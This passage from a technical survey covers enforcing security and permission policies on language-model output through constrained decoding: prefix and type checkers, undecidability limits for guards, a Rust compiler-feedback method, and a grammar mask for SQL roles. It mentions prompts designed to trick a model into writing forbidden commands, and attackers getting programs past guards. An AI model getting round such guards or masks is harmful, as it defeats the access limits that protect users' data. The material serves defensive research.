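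For other policies, a question that is decidable with a length limit may still be impractical to answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of twenty tokens. A good algorithm may avoid trying them all, but *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives a case that probably has no fast algorithm. In that case, the text states a hard puzzle and then a proposed solution, and the policy permits the text if the solution is correct.

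Suppose the puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "*a* or *b*" and "not *a*, or *b*", and the solution assigns a value to each variable. To check a finished text, the checker only has to substitute the values into the conditions. But when the model has written only the conditions, the prefix check has to determine whether any assignment satisfies them all, which is the satisfiability problem. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves this problem in time polynomial in the puzzle's length. A length limit doesn't help, because the solution has only one value per variable.

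Kim and colleagues use this construction to prove that, if P ≠ NP, then for some model and some easily checked constraint, no efficient token-by-token generator produces exactly the model's distribution restricted to permitted texts. They conclude that strictly guaranteeing a constraint while staying close to the original model requires generating complete texts and keeping only those that pass. This can take very many attempts if the model rarely satisfies the constraint.

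A perfect prefix check guarantees only that a permitted continuation exists, and the model may be very unlikely to write it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the text must end at a fixed position, a constraint that a checker can enforce by counting. The model in this example writes a random assignment of values to the variables of a logical formula. It then ends the text on time if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise writes one more token first. Finding out whether this model could ever produce a text of the required length is as hard as finding out whether the formula can be satisfied. Actual language models almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero, but they can make it so improbable that the difference hardly matters.

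According to Pachet and Roy, the easy cases include any constraint that can be fully decided from an opening stretch of text of bounded length. For example, a rule might require a licence notice in the first ten lines. Once the notice is there, the rest of the file cannot violate the rule.

### Input that may be sanitised later

Fu and colleagues object that a half-written program may still sanitise its input later. This seems to rule out enforcing many security policies on unfinished code. Livshits repeats the objection and concludes that diffusion models are a better basis for enforcing security, because they make the whole program available to check.

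The objection is right that a checker should not reject a program just because it reads raw input. But the checker can wait and reject the unsafe use. One of the test prompts written by Fu and colleagues asks the model to delete an email address, supplied by a visitor to a website, from a database. If the model pastes the address into a database command, an attacker can send text that changes the command. This is SQL injection. The standard protection is to pass the address separately, so that the database treats it only as data. A checker for this rule could respond as follows:

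| Text the model has written or proposes | What the checker records | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `email = request.args.get('email')` | `email` is raw input | accepts it |
| `query = "DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"` | `query` contains raw input | accepts it |
| `cursor.execute(query)` | a command contains raw input | rejects the closing bracket |
| `cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))` | `email` is passed as data | accepts it |

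The checker accepts the second line because the program might never use `query`, or might replace it. In the third line, it waits for the closing bracket because `query` might be the beginning of a longer name. Sanitising after that line would be too late because the database would already have received the command.

Livshits adds the words "at a later point in execution" to the argument, but sanitising an input at a later point in execution than its use doesn't protect anything. What makes the checker's task harder is code that comes later in the text but runs earlier. This loop is an example:

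```python
query = "SELECT name FROM users"
while True:
    cursor.execute(query)
    query = input()
```

When the model writes the third line, `query` is a fixed and harmless command. The fourth line replaces it with raw input, which the third line will use in the next iteration. The model could still correct this by adding a line that replaces `query` with something safe. The checker therefore has to wait until the model tries to end the loop body, and prevent it from doing so while `query` still holds raw input. It enforces this as it enforces the rule about closing files, by withholding a token until an obligation is met.

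If a function passes its argument to the database, whether that is safe depends on calls the model may not have written yet. The checker can record that the argument must be clean and test each call as it is generated. How much it has to store depends on how far apart a problem and its fix usually are. Livshits observes that most security fixes take only a line or two and stay within one function. He offers this as a reason to use diffusion models, but it also makes left-to-right checking easier, because the checker would need to keep most requirements only briefly.

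Part of the difficulty remains even if the model drafts the whole program at once, because deciding exactly whether a program is safe requires predicting its behaviour. An unsafe database call does no harm if it is in a function that never runs, and a programmer may write a sanitising routine that the checker doesn't recognise. A practical checker instead enforces a stricter rule on the text, for instance that no database command may contain raw input unless it has passed through a routine on an approved list. This rule rejects some safe programs, and it is sound only if the approved routines sanitise input correctly and the rule covers every way to reach the database.

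Fu and colleagues also tried MuCoLa, a method that revises the whole output together. On StarCoder2-3B, a small code model, 39.60% of MuCoLa's programs passed both the functional tests and two security scanners, compared with 59.56% for their left-to-right method. Among the programs that worked, MuCoLa did slightly better on security, at 66.66% against 59.76%, but far fewer of its programs worked. Access to the whole text therefore gave no overall advantage in their one direct comparison. This is only weak evidence on the objection, because both methods used required and banned phrases as constraints, and neither tracked what happens to raw input.

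### Judging programs by what they do

A cleverer checker might be able to judge the Goldbach program, hard as it is, but Amer and colleagues prove that no checker can judge every case when a policy is about behaviour. Their paper is a preprint (v0.1, November 2026), but its main proofs are easy to check because they are short and rest on textbook results.

They define a program's behaviour as the sequence of actions it performs on each possible input. A policy is behavioural if it gives the same verdict on any two programs with the same behaviour. Policy B is behavioural, but policy A is not, because it bans a function's name from the text.

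Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for actions, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result. In their version, every behavioural policy is undecidable unless it permits all programs or forbids all programs.

To see why it holds for policy B, take any machine *e* and build this program:

```
simulate machine e on its own code, performing no action
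open a network connection
```

If *e* halts on its own code, the simulation ends and the program opens a connection. Otherwise, the program never opens one and so complies with the policy. An algorithm that could decide policy B for every program could therefore decide whether *e* halts on its own code, which is again the halting problem.

The general proof changes only the second line. If the policy permits programs that do nothing, the second line runs any program that the policy forbids. If the policy forbids programs that do nothing, the second line runs a program that it permits. In both cases, the verdict on the combined program reveals whether *e* halts.

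A corollary is that, for any set of harmful actions, an algorithm can eventually detect every harmful program, but no algorithm can eventually confirm the safety of every safe program. Detection works by running the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, until it performs a harmful action. A scanner that runs code in a test environment can therefore find any violation given enough time, but if it hasn't found one yet, it may still have missed one, no matter how long it has searched.

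### When an exact guard exists

Amer and colleagues define a guard as an algorithm that receives the prompt and the finished output and either blocks the output or passes it. They assume that the model can produce every finite text. Their central theorem has two parts:

1. An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.
2. If the policy is undecidable, no guard can get by with a finite number of mistakes. A sound one will block an endless supply of permitted texts, and a permissive one will let through an endless supply of forbidden texts.

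One direction of the first part is immediate, since an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a text *w* is forbidden. We run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it produces *w*, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every text. We then give the guard that prompt and *w*, and its output shows whether *w* is forbidden.

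The second part follows from the first. If a guard were wrong on only finitely many texts, one could list them in a table and reverse the verdict on each. The corrected guard would then decide the policy, which is impossible because the policy is undecidable. A sound guard never passes a forbidden text, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

Random choices don't help a guard enforce an undecidable policy. If the guard always reaches a verdict, it will be wrong with probability at least one half on some output. This limit also applies to guards that are themselves language models.

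The theorem concerns judging arbitrary programs, which a constrained decoder doesn't need to do. It can steer the model towards programs that are easy to judge. This gives soundness, but another result in the same paper shows that any generator whose outputs all comply with policy B misses infinitely many safe programs. Running the generator on all prompts and all random choices would list all its outputs. If only finitely many safe programs were missing, one could add them by hand and obtain a list of all safe programs, which the corollary rules out. This applies to the decoder and the model together, however the decoder chooses, withholds or takes back tokens.

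A decoder can rule out some program texts without ruling out any safe behaviour. For example, it could require every program to run inside a wrapper that stops it just before it opens a connection. Every output would then comply, and although the model could no longer write a safe program without the wrapper, it could still write a wrapped one that behaves exactly the same. This is program rewriting in the sense of Hamlen and colleagues, carried out while the model writes, and it works only if the program cannot get around the wrapper.

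### Where the theorem does not apply

Amer and colleagues set out several limits to their result. If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, so an exact guard could in principle look them up in a table. But no algorithm can produce the right table for every length, because someone could then decide the policy for any text by generating the table for that text's length. In the step-counting example, a length limit immediately gave a usable test because the policy was decidable on finished texts and only prefixes were hard to judge. With policy B, one first has to find out which finished programs belong in the table.

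Exactness is also possible if the programs are restricted. If every program the model writes stops within a number of steps that an algorithm can calculate from its text, the checker can decide whether the program performs a harmful action on a given input by running it. A rule about layout or naming doesn't have this effect if the programs can still compute whatever they could before. One can instead restrict the policy. "The program opens no connection in its first million steps on this input" is decidable, but it is no longer a behavioural policy, since two programs that perform the same actions at different speeds can receive different verdicts.

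A guard that is wrong on infinitely many texts may still be wrong very rarely in ordinary use, because the theorem gives no lower bound on the average error rate. If a model's outputs follow a fixed probability distribution, then for any δ > 0 some finite set of texts has a total probability of more than 1 − δ. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and the probability that it blocks a permitted output is less than δ. Such a guard exists for every policy, although for an undecidable policy no single method can construct one from every finite set.

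Low average error is less reassuring when someone is trying to get a forbidden program past the guard. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, however well the guard handles everyone else. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million (invented figures), the expected loss is at least $500 per use. A sound guard reduces σ to zero. By the theorem, such a guard is possible for any policy, but if the policy is undecidable, the guard must block some permitted programs.

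## How do checkers decide whether unfinished code can still be completed?

No algorithm can test every unfinished program against every policy, but checkers exist for several useful rules about program text. Grammar rules are the easiest to check. Checking type rules requires searching through what the model might write next. The first checker to apply Rust's memory rules to unfinished code uses the ordinary compiler for most of the work.

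### Grammar

A grammar lists the ways to build a valid text from smaller parts. In a grammar for sums, for example, a sum is either a number or a sum followed by `+` and a number. An incremental parser reads the text piece by piece and tracks what may come next. After `1+`, a number must come next, so the parser accepts a digit and rejects a second `+`. For a programming language, the parser must also track which brackets and statements are still open. If the text can be read in several ways, the parser keeps every reading until later text rules some out.

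As long as the parser can continue, the model can complete the text by finishing whatever is open. This assumes that every rule in the grammar can finish. A rule cannot finish if, for example, it requires a kind of statement to always contain another statement of the same kind. Developers can find and remove such rules beforehand. The parser then accepts exactly the prefixes that can still become valid, and Nagy and colleagues confirm that checkers for ordinary (context-free) grammars can be both sound and permissive.

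A grammar gives a security policy exact control over the wording of code. It can leave out a banned function name, as policy A requires, or whole operations, so it can also be used to grant permissions. But a context-free grammar can't track which names a program has declared or their types. In experiments by Mündler and colleagues, about 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript were failed type checks, and only about 6% were syntax errors.

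### Types

A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a string (a piece of text), and type rules determine which operations apply to which types. In this unfinished function, the model is about to convert a value to a whole number:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) &&
    parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` requires a string, but `num` is a number. Mündler and colleagues compare five ways of continuing:

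| Next text | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | a bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | the program has declared no name `number` |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | the first argument is a number |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | this turns the number into a string |

Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. With the type check it wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

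The prefix contains a number where a string belongs, so a naive checker would reject it. To accept it, the checker must find an operation that produces a string from a number.

The checker is an automaton that reads one character at a time, so it doesn't matter where the model's tokens begin and end. Each state records which piece of syntax the automaton is reading, the names declared so far with their types, and the type that the current expression must have. The automaton can be in several states at once. If a program has declared `x` as a number and `xy` as a string, the automaton has to allow for both after reading `x`.

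Mündler and colleagues check unfinished code with what they call a prefix automaton, in which every reachable state can still lead to acceptance given some further text. An ordinary automaton may enter a state from which it can never accept. The checker runs the prefix automaton on the code written so far, which has a valid completion if and only if at least one state remains.

They assemble the automaton from smaller ones for names, literal values, expressions and statements. Joining two prefix automata as alternatives gives another prefix automaton, and so does joining them in sequence, as long as the later one accepts at least one text. The hard part is an expression that must have a particular type. For the argument of `parseInt`, the checker works as follows:

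1. It finds the types the expression could have if it ended with the current name or value. For `num`, the only one is `number`.
2. It lists the operations that apply to that type and the type each one produces. Reading the member `.toString` of a number gives a function that takes no arguments and returns a string, written `() => string`.
3. It repeats this from each new type until it reaches the required one. Calling the function gives `string`, so the search succeeds.

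```
number  --.toString-->  () => string  --()-->  string
```

The search marks the types it has visited so that it doesn't explore them again, but it could still run forever. Every function in TypeScript has a member `valueOf`, which is a function that returns the original function, so a program can keep producing more deeply nested function types. The search therefore skips any type more deeply nested than both the starting type and the goal, unless it leads to a basic type that the search has not yet seen. For example, on the way from `number` to `string`, it skips `() => number` but explores `() => string`.

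With this shortcut, the checker can miss a valid continuation, but whenever it reports one, a real chain of operations exists. It is therefore sound but not permissive. ChopChop's checker for a subset of TypeScript is instead permissive but not sound. Mündler and colleagues prove soundness for a small core language, but for the TypeScript version they rely on about 400 tests and frequent comparison with the official compiler.

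The checker also restricts the language, which makes soundness easier to achieve. In full TypeScript, a function defined further down could be named `number`, so `ber` could lead to a valid program. The checker can reject `ber` at the letter `b` because its subset of TypeScript doesn't allow a program to use a function before declaring it.

The automaton also requires a function declared to return a number to do so on every path through its code. In one case, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop that returns the largest divisor it finds, and then generated the function's closing bracket. For a negative input the loop never runs, so the function would return nothing. The checker rejected the bracket, and the model added `return 1`.

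### What type constraints achieved

Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. The models wrote functions from a description, translated them from Python, and repaired programs that had failed to compile. For HumanEval, each model attempted 159 exercises four times, for a total of 636 programs. The table gives the results for writing from a description. The "perfect syntax" column is an estimate that assumes every program with a syntax error would have compiled under a grammar check.

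| Model | Compilation failures, no constraints | Perfect syntax | Type constraints | Programs passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 92 | 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 41 | 13 | 56.6% → 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 13 | 2 | 69.5% → 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 25 | 5 | 68.9% → 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 71 | 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 17 | 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% |

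Type constraints removed an average of 75.3% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP across the models. Eliminating all syntax errors would have removed 9.0% and 4.9%, respectively.

The checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript (it lacks user-defined classes and most imports, for example), so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the failures with the checker on. Some of the improvement in these figures may therefore come from the second attempt, which the unconstrained models didn't get.

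The effect on whether programs work was smaller. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by a relative 3.5% on average for code written from a description and 5.0% for translation. Most programs already compiled, and a program that compiles can still compute the wrong thing. For repair, where every program had failed to compile, the relative increase was 37.0%.

Some compilation errors remained because the model reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds before finishing the program. In one case, CodeLlama 34B tried to use `.sort` on a number. After the checker rejected this, the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding string operations until it reached the token limit.

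Type checking can't determine whether code complies with policy B or policy E. A call that opens a network connection has a type like any other call, and the archivist's and the extortionist's programs for encrypting a folder are both well typed.

But types can enforce a security rule if someone designs them to. Suppose a database library accepts only commands of a special type, `SafeQuery`, and only approved routines produce values of this type. The search that found `.toString()` for a number would then find one of those routines for raw input, and the checker would reject any direct use of the input. The designer would also have to close loopholes such as `as any`, which is in the TypeScript subset. It makes the type checker accept a value in place of nearly any other type, so a model could use it to pass raw input off as a `SafeQuery`.

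### Analysing every program a prefix could become

The prefix automaton combines type rules with details of spelling and punctuation, so adding a new rule means reworking the automaton. ChopChop, by Nagy and colleagues, separates the two. It works out the set of all programs that a prefix could become, removes those that break the rule, and checks whether any are left. It represents these programs as syntax trees, which show a program's structure without its spacing or punctuation.

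The set is usually infinite, so the system needs a finite description of it. Take the policy that permits only sums of odd numbers with an even total, and the prefix `1+2+`. If *T* is the set of all sums that begin this way, then

*T* = {1+2+*n*} ∪ {*t*+*n* : *t* in *T*},

where *n* is any whole number. The first part contains the sums with one more number. The second part extends a sum that is already in *T*, so the description refers to itself.

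The user supplies functions called pruners, each of which removes the programs that break one rule. A pruner for odd numbers empties the first part of *T*, because every sum in it contains 2. It keeps the second part, but only with odd *n* and with *t* drawn from the pruned set:

*T*′ = {*t*+*n* : *t* in *T*′, *n* odd}.

To check whether *T*′ contains anything, the system starts by assuming that it is empty, then looks for a way to build a member. The only way is to extend an existing member. Since there is none, the system concludes that *T*′ is empty and rejects the prefix.

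In the prefix `1+2`, by contrast, the last digit may be a complete number or the start of a longer one, and the system allows for both. The pruner removes `1+2` itself and every longer sum that contains the number 2, but it keeps sums such as `1+21`. A second pruner, which keeps only sums with even totals, also keeps `1+21`, because 22 is even. The prefix survives because at least one possible completion remains.

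When a pruner meets a part of the description that it is already processing, the system links back to that part instead of starting on it again. This lets it prune an infinite set in finitely many steps, but doesn't guarantee that every user-written pruner will finish. A pruner may also keep too much when an exact answer is impossible, so the final check has to catch any forbidden programs that remain.

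Nagy and colleagues used ChopChop to enforce type safety in part of TypeScript and, separately, to require that the model's program be equivalent to a reference program. Two programs count as equivalent if a given list of rewriting rules can turn one into the other. For instance, a rule might allow `x * 2` to become `x + x`. Their equivalence checker is both sound and permissive. In January 2026, they reported at POPL, a programming languages conference, that ChopChop improved success rates across a range of models and tasks.

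Checking equivalence can preserve a program's behaviour, which checking types doesn't. Suppose a company has established that a program never opens a network connection and asks a model to make it faster. If every rewriting rule preserves the program's actions, no output that passes the check can add a connection, so policy B still holds. This is consistent with policy B being undecidable, because someone has already judged the original program and the checker only has to compare the new one with it. The method needs a trusted original, and it preserves any vulnerability that the original contains.

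A pruner could also enforce policy A on the syntax tree by removing every call to a banned function. Unlike a simple text search, it would ignore the function's name in comments and quoted text. It would still miss calls where the program assembles the function's name while running.

### Closing an unfinished program so that a compiler can judge it

The TypeScript checker of Mündler and colleagues has 11,249 lines of code and covers part of the language, while the official compiler has over 427,000. Rust's rules are more complicated, and nobody had built a prefix checker for them. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues avoid rewriting the rules by using a method they call generative compilation. A component they call a sealor turns an unfinished program into a complete one, which the ordinary compiler then checks. The result for a prefix *c* is *C*(*S*(*c*)), where *S* is the sealor and *C* is the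 compiler.

Take a simplified version of the Rust function from the first section, in which `tag` is a view into the first eight characters of a message:

```rust
fn summarise(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &text[..8];
    text.drain(..8);
    let prio = tag.
```

The third line removes the part of the message that `tag` refers to. The full stop in the fourth line commits the program to using `tag` afterwards. The sealor produces this:

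```rust
fn summarise(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &text[..8];
    text.drain(..8);
    &tag;
    hole_val()
}
```

It has made three changes:

1. It drops `let prio =`, because the declaration is unfinished, and keeps the value that the model was writing.
2. It turns `tag.` into `&tag`, a use of `tag` that makes no assumption about what comes after the full stop.
3. It adds `hole_val()`, a placeholder that fits any type, as the function's result, and closes the bracket.

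The compiler rejects the sealed program because it uses `tag` after the message has changed. The sealor's additions cannot cause this error, so it must come from the model's own code. If the model had written only `let prio = tag`, the sealor would have discarded the unfinished name and the compiler would have correctly accepted the result.

The system then maps the error's location back to the model's text and restarts generation with the partial program and the error message in the prompt. In the example, the model repairs the second line by making `tag` a separate copy. A constrained decoder that never removes text it has generated could have blocked the full stop, but it could not have changed the second line, which contains the mistake. Restarting also requires no access to the model's probabilities.

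The sealor has to avoid causing errors that later code could still prevent. For example, Rust rejects a loop that moves a value out of a variable without replacing it, because the variable would be empty on the next iteration. If the loop body is unfinished, the model may still write the replacement, so the sealor ends the body with `panic!()`, an instruction that stops the program. No second iteration can then follow, and the compiler doesn't raise the error. Once the model closes the loop, the compiler checks it in full. Delaying the check in this way also solved the earlier problem of a loop that replaced a database command with raw input.

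Other errors depend on code elsewhere in the file, such as a call to a function that the model may define later. The system hides these errors while the model is writing and reports any that remain at the end.

The sealor doesn't search through types, so it can detect a type error later than type-constrained decoding does, as the `parseInt` example shows. Suppose a Rust function `f` requires a string and the model has written `f(num`, where `num` is a number. Type-constrained decoding would look for an operation that leads from a number to a string and reject the prefix if there were none. The sealor replaces the unfinished argument with something that fits any type, so it can't detect the error until the model writes a comma. It then keeps `num` as a finished argument and adds placeholders for the missing ones, and the compiler reports the wrong type. Type-constrained decoding would also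 reject the comma if it had accepted `f(num`.

### What is proved about the sealor

The proofs cover Featherweight Rust, a small model of the language with variables, ownership and borrowing but no branches or loops. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues wrote them in Lean, software that checks each step. The two main results both assume a compiler that judges complete programs correctly.

The sealor is permissive on every prefix, meaning that if some continuation makes the text a valid program, the sealed version is valid too. The proof goes through each form that unfinished code can take and shows that any valid continuation must already meet every condition the sealed program has to meet. For example, if the model is partway through giving a new variable a value, the sealor keeps only the value, which must be valid in every valid continuation.

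The sealor is also sound, and therefore exact, at the end of a statement inside a block, just after the semicolon. There it adds only empty values and a closing bracket, which the model could have written itself, so if the compiler accepts the sealed program, the prefix can be completed.

In the middle of a statement, the sealor may fail to detect that the code can no longer be completed validly. For example, the model might be copying a variable whose name starts with `x` when the value of every such variable has already been moved elsewhere. The sealor discards the unfinished copy, so the compiler reports no error until the model finishes the name.

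For real Rust, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues argue informally, one language feature at a time. They reasonably point out that a proof about a formal model would apply only as far as the model matched the actual compiler. But informal arguments can easily overlook something, and when they formalized Featherweight Rust in Lean, they had to correct several of its published typing rules. A mistake in the sealor for real Rust could cause false or late alarms, but it couldn't make an invalid program pass, because the compiler's unmodified rules apply to the finished text.

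### What early compiler feedback achieved

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on two tasks. In the first, the models translated C libraries into Rust, one file at a time. The researchers started with 100 libraries and removed those that GPT 5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 could already translate without feedback. This left 20 libraries, on which failure rates are higher than on typical work. In the second task, the models completed 30 small programs using libraries whose interfaces had recently changed. Each model attempted every task twice.

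Without any feedback, 65.9% of the outputs failed to compile, averaged over models and tasks. Compiler feedback on finished files reduced this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during generation reduced it to 13.1%. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for feedback on finished files only, and the figure after it is for both kinds of feedback.

| Model | Translation: fails to compile | Translation: passes tests | Changed libraries: fails to compile | Changed libraries: passes tests |
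|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% → 2.6% | 61.0% → 62.3% | 6.7% → 0.0% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 3.9% → 1.8% | 61.0% → 61.8% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 75.0% → 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.0% → 10.5% | 50.4% → 52.2% | 16.7% → 13.3% | 78.3% → 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.6% → 11.0% | 39.9% → 53.9% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 17.1% → 15.4% | 51.3% → 50.4% | 45.0% → 16.7% | 53.3% → 71.7% |
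| Qwen 3.5 397B | 13.2% → 12.7% | 54.8% → 53.1% | 21.7% → 15.0% | 68.3% → 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.0% → 35.1% | 30.3% → 33.3% | 43.3% → 43.3% | 48.3% → 41.7% |

Early feedback reduced compilation failures in 13 of the 14 combinations and made no difference in the other. The reduction was statistically significant in nine. Some of the differences were only a few programs. On the changed libraries, where each model produced 60 outputs, Claude Opus 4.8 went from four compilation failures to none and produced only one more working program. The large gains were for Kimi K2.7 Code on translation and GLM 5.2 on the changed libraries. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, often wrote the same faulty beginning again after a rejection.

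Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured how early the method finds errors by replaying 961 faulty files through it. The median delay was 3 lines past the location that the compiler would later report, compared with 14 lines when checking only finished functions and 89 when waiting for the whole file. Most of the longest delays involved undefined names, which the checker has to accept while a definition could still follow.

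### What Rust's guarantee covers

Type mismatches made up over a third of the errors reported during generation, but the reports also included violations of Rust's borrowing rules. These rules matter for security because they ensure that a program in ordinary Rust that compiles will never use memory after releasing it, which is a common source of vulnerabilities in C. To guarantee this for every run, the compiler also rejects some safe programs.

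The guarantee has an exception for Rust blocks marked `unsafe`, in which the programmer takes over responsibility for some of the checks. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues told the models not to use these blocks, but a prompt can't enforce this. A compiler setting can forbid them in the program's own code, but not in the libraries it uses.

Memory safety doesn't help with policy B or policy E. A program can send a stolen file over the network, or encrypt someone's documents for ransom, without a memory error.

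The sealor can still be combined with a compiler that enforces other rules. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues mention information-flow security as another guarantee compilers can provide. A compiler that enforces it labels secret data and rejects code that might leak that data to an outsider. This is a stricter version of policy D. With a sealor for that language, the same check could run while the model is writing. Someone would first have to show that the placeholders cause no false alarms under the new rules, since a placeholder that fits any type would also need a secrecy label that fits any context.

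## Can permissions be built into the language the model may write?

In a company database, an analyst might be allowed to read orders but not to delete them or access the payroll. When a language model translates the analyst's questions into SQL, the standard language for database commands, its queries have to respect the same limits. One way to ensure this is to remove the forbidden commands and names from the grammar that controls the model's output.

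Describing the limits in the prompt is simpler but unreliable. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user's permissions along with each question. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on Spider, a widely used set of test questions, and in 17.8% on LiveSQLBench, which imitates business use. Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B, a small model specialised in SQL, broke them in 65.1% on a third set, BIRD. These figures include cases where the model should have refused but wrote a query from permitted data instead.

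### From a role to a grammar

*GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) builds each role's permissions into the mask. It starts with a full grammar of the database's SQL dialect and removes the rules the role may not use. It then removes any rules that can no longer form part of a complete statement, since these would lead the model into dead ends. Finally, it takes table and column names from the database's catalogue and allows only those on the role's list.

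Arjmandi's example is an analyst who may only read. The database contains the tables `employees`, `employees_public`, `orders` and `salaries`, and the analyst's list leaves out `salaries`. An incremental parser tracks what may come next:

| Text so far | Proposed token | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `delete` | rejects | every statement in this grammar begins with `select` |
| nothing | `de` | rejects | no permitted statement begins with these letters |
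| nothing | `select` | accepts | it begins a permitted statement |
| `select * from ` | `sal` | rejects | no table on the list begins this way |
| `select * from emplo` | `yer` | rejects | no table on the list begins with `employer` |
| `select * from emplo` | `yees` | accepts | it completes `employees` |
| `select * from employees` | end token | rejects | the statement still needs a semicolon |
| `select * from employees;` | end token | accepts | the statement is complete |

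The full grammar also has rules for `insert`, `update` and `delete`, but the analyst's version does not. The mask compares the spelling of every token with what the grammar allows, so the model can't assemble `delete` from smaller tokens. A malicious prompt can make `delete` the model's most probable first token, but the procedure still sets its probability to zero. If the grammar allows quoted text, `delete` may appear there, but the database would treat it as data, not a command.

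A grammar that allows an analyst only `select` statements does not make the role read-only in every database. In PostgreSQL, for instance, a `select` can call a stored function that deletes rows, so the grammar would also have to limit which functions the analyst may call.

The analyst's grammar also has no way to express a refusal. If someone asks the model to delete last year's orders, it still has to write a `select`, perhaps one that lists them. Fei and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed models only the permitted parts of a database. In about 266 of 1,534 cases on BIRD, GPT-5-mini should have refused but instead wrote a query from permitted columns, compared with 126 when it could see the whole database. Such a query reads no forbidden data, but the user may mistake the result for an answer to the original question.

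### How well the mask has been tested

Arjmandi tested the mask without a language model, using a program that searches every possible combination of tokens for a way to spell forbidden names. All 58 attempts, which covered different roles, targets and positions in a query, failed. The program did reach all nine permitted targets included as controls, so the failures were not due to a broken test. In a separate test, a model given 12 prompts designed to trick it into writing forbidden words produced none.

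The spelling test is the stronger evidence because it tests the mask directly and doesn't depend on what a model writes. Twelve prompts are too few to establish a low failure rate, although the mask should work the same way for any prompt.

A software bug is the more likely source of failure. GRID saves time by storing and reusing masks. An earlier version shared some masks between databases, and a randomised test found that it had applied a mask containing one database's names to a query on another. The parser can't detect this kind of error later, because a forbidden name is still a well-formed name.

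All of these results come from GRID's developer, evolutionID, where Arjmandi works. The paper describes the system as the subject of a patent application, and a shorter version of the paper is under review at a conference. No independent test of GRID seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The benchmark by Fei and colleagues would be suitable for such a test, but they did not include GRID.

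### Making every query complete

GRID tracks how many tokens the shortest completion of the query would take, so that every query finishes within the length limit. When the remaining allowance falls to that number plus a safety margin, GRID stops drawing tokens from the model and writes the shortest completion itself, followed by the end token. It counts tokens rather than SQL words because a single table name can take several tokens.

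Suppose the model has written `select * from emplo` and has almost no tokens left. GRID adds `yees;` and stops. If the model was about to add a condition such as `where region = 'north'`, the finished query returns every employee instead of a few. The query is valid and within the analyst's permissions, but it doesn't answer the question.

In a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, all 1,000 outputs were valid statements, but GRID had to finish 706 of them. The result supports the guarantee that every output is complete, but it is little evidence of whether the outputs were useful.

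The guarantee applies only when GRID runs the generation loop. If it just supplies masks to another program, it can't add tokens, so the length limit may still cut a query short.

It also assumes that every name on the list fits the grammar's general rule for names. One Spider database has a column named `Official_ratings_(millions)`, and the grammar didn't allow brackets in column names. The model could begin the name, but no token could complete it, so the mask was empty. GRID now checks the names before generation starts.

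### Why the mask cannot enforce column permissions

Suppose the analyst may see the salaries offered in job adverts but not what employees earn. Two tables, `job_ads` and `employees`, each have a column named `salary`, and the model could write either of these queries:

```sql
select t.salary from job_ads as t;
select t.salary from employees as t;
```

The first query is permitted and the second is not. In both, `t` is an alias, a short name that the query gives to a table. When the model writes `t.salary`, nothing yet shows which table `t` will stand for.

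Arjmandi states in Proposition 11 that no left-to-right mask based on a context-free grammar can enforce column permissions that differ between tables. Arjmandi gives two reasons. A SQL query lists columns before the tables they come from, and a context-free grammar cannot match an alias to its table.

Word order alone would not rule this out, because a checker could accept `t.salary`, record it, and reject the query if it later makes `t` an alias for `employees`. The earlier checker for database commands worked in much the same way, accepting raw input and rejecting only an unsafe use of it. But here the checker has to record which alias the model used with which column, and a query can use any name as an alias. A context-free grammar can't match arbitrary names, for the same reason that it can't track which variables a program has declared. Proposition 11 therefore limits what grammars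 can do. It doesn't rule out a checker that keeps its own record of names, or a version of SQL that restricts aliases.

### Checking the finished query

GRID enforces column permissions after the model has finished writing the query. A second checker parses the query, works out which table each alias stands for, and compares the columns with the policy. In the example, it finds that `t` means `employees` and reports `t.salary` as a violation. It flagged every column violation in Arjmandi's test cases. This is early enough to protect the data if the check happens before the query runs.

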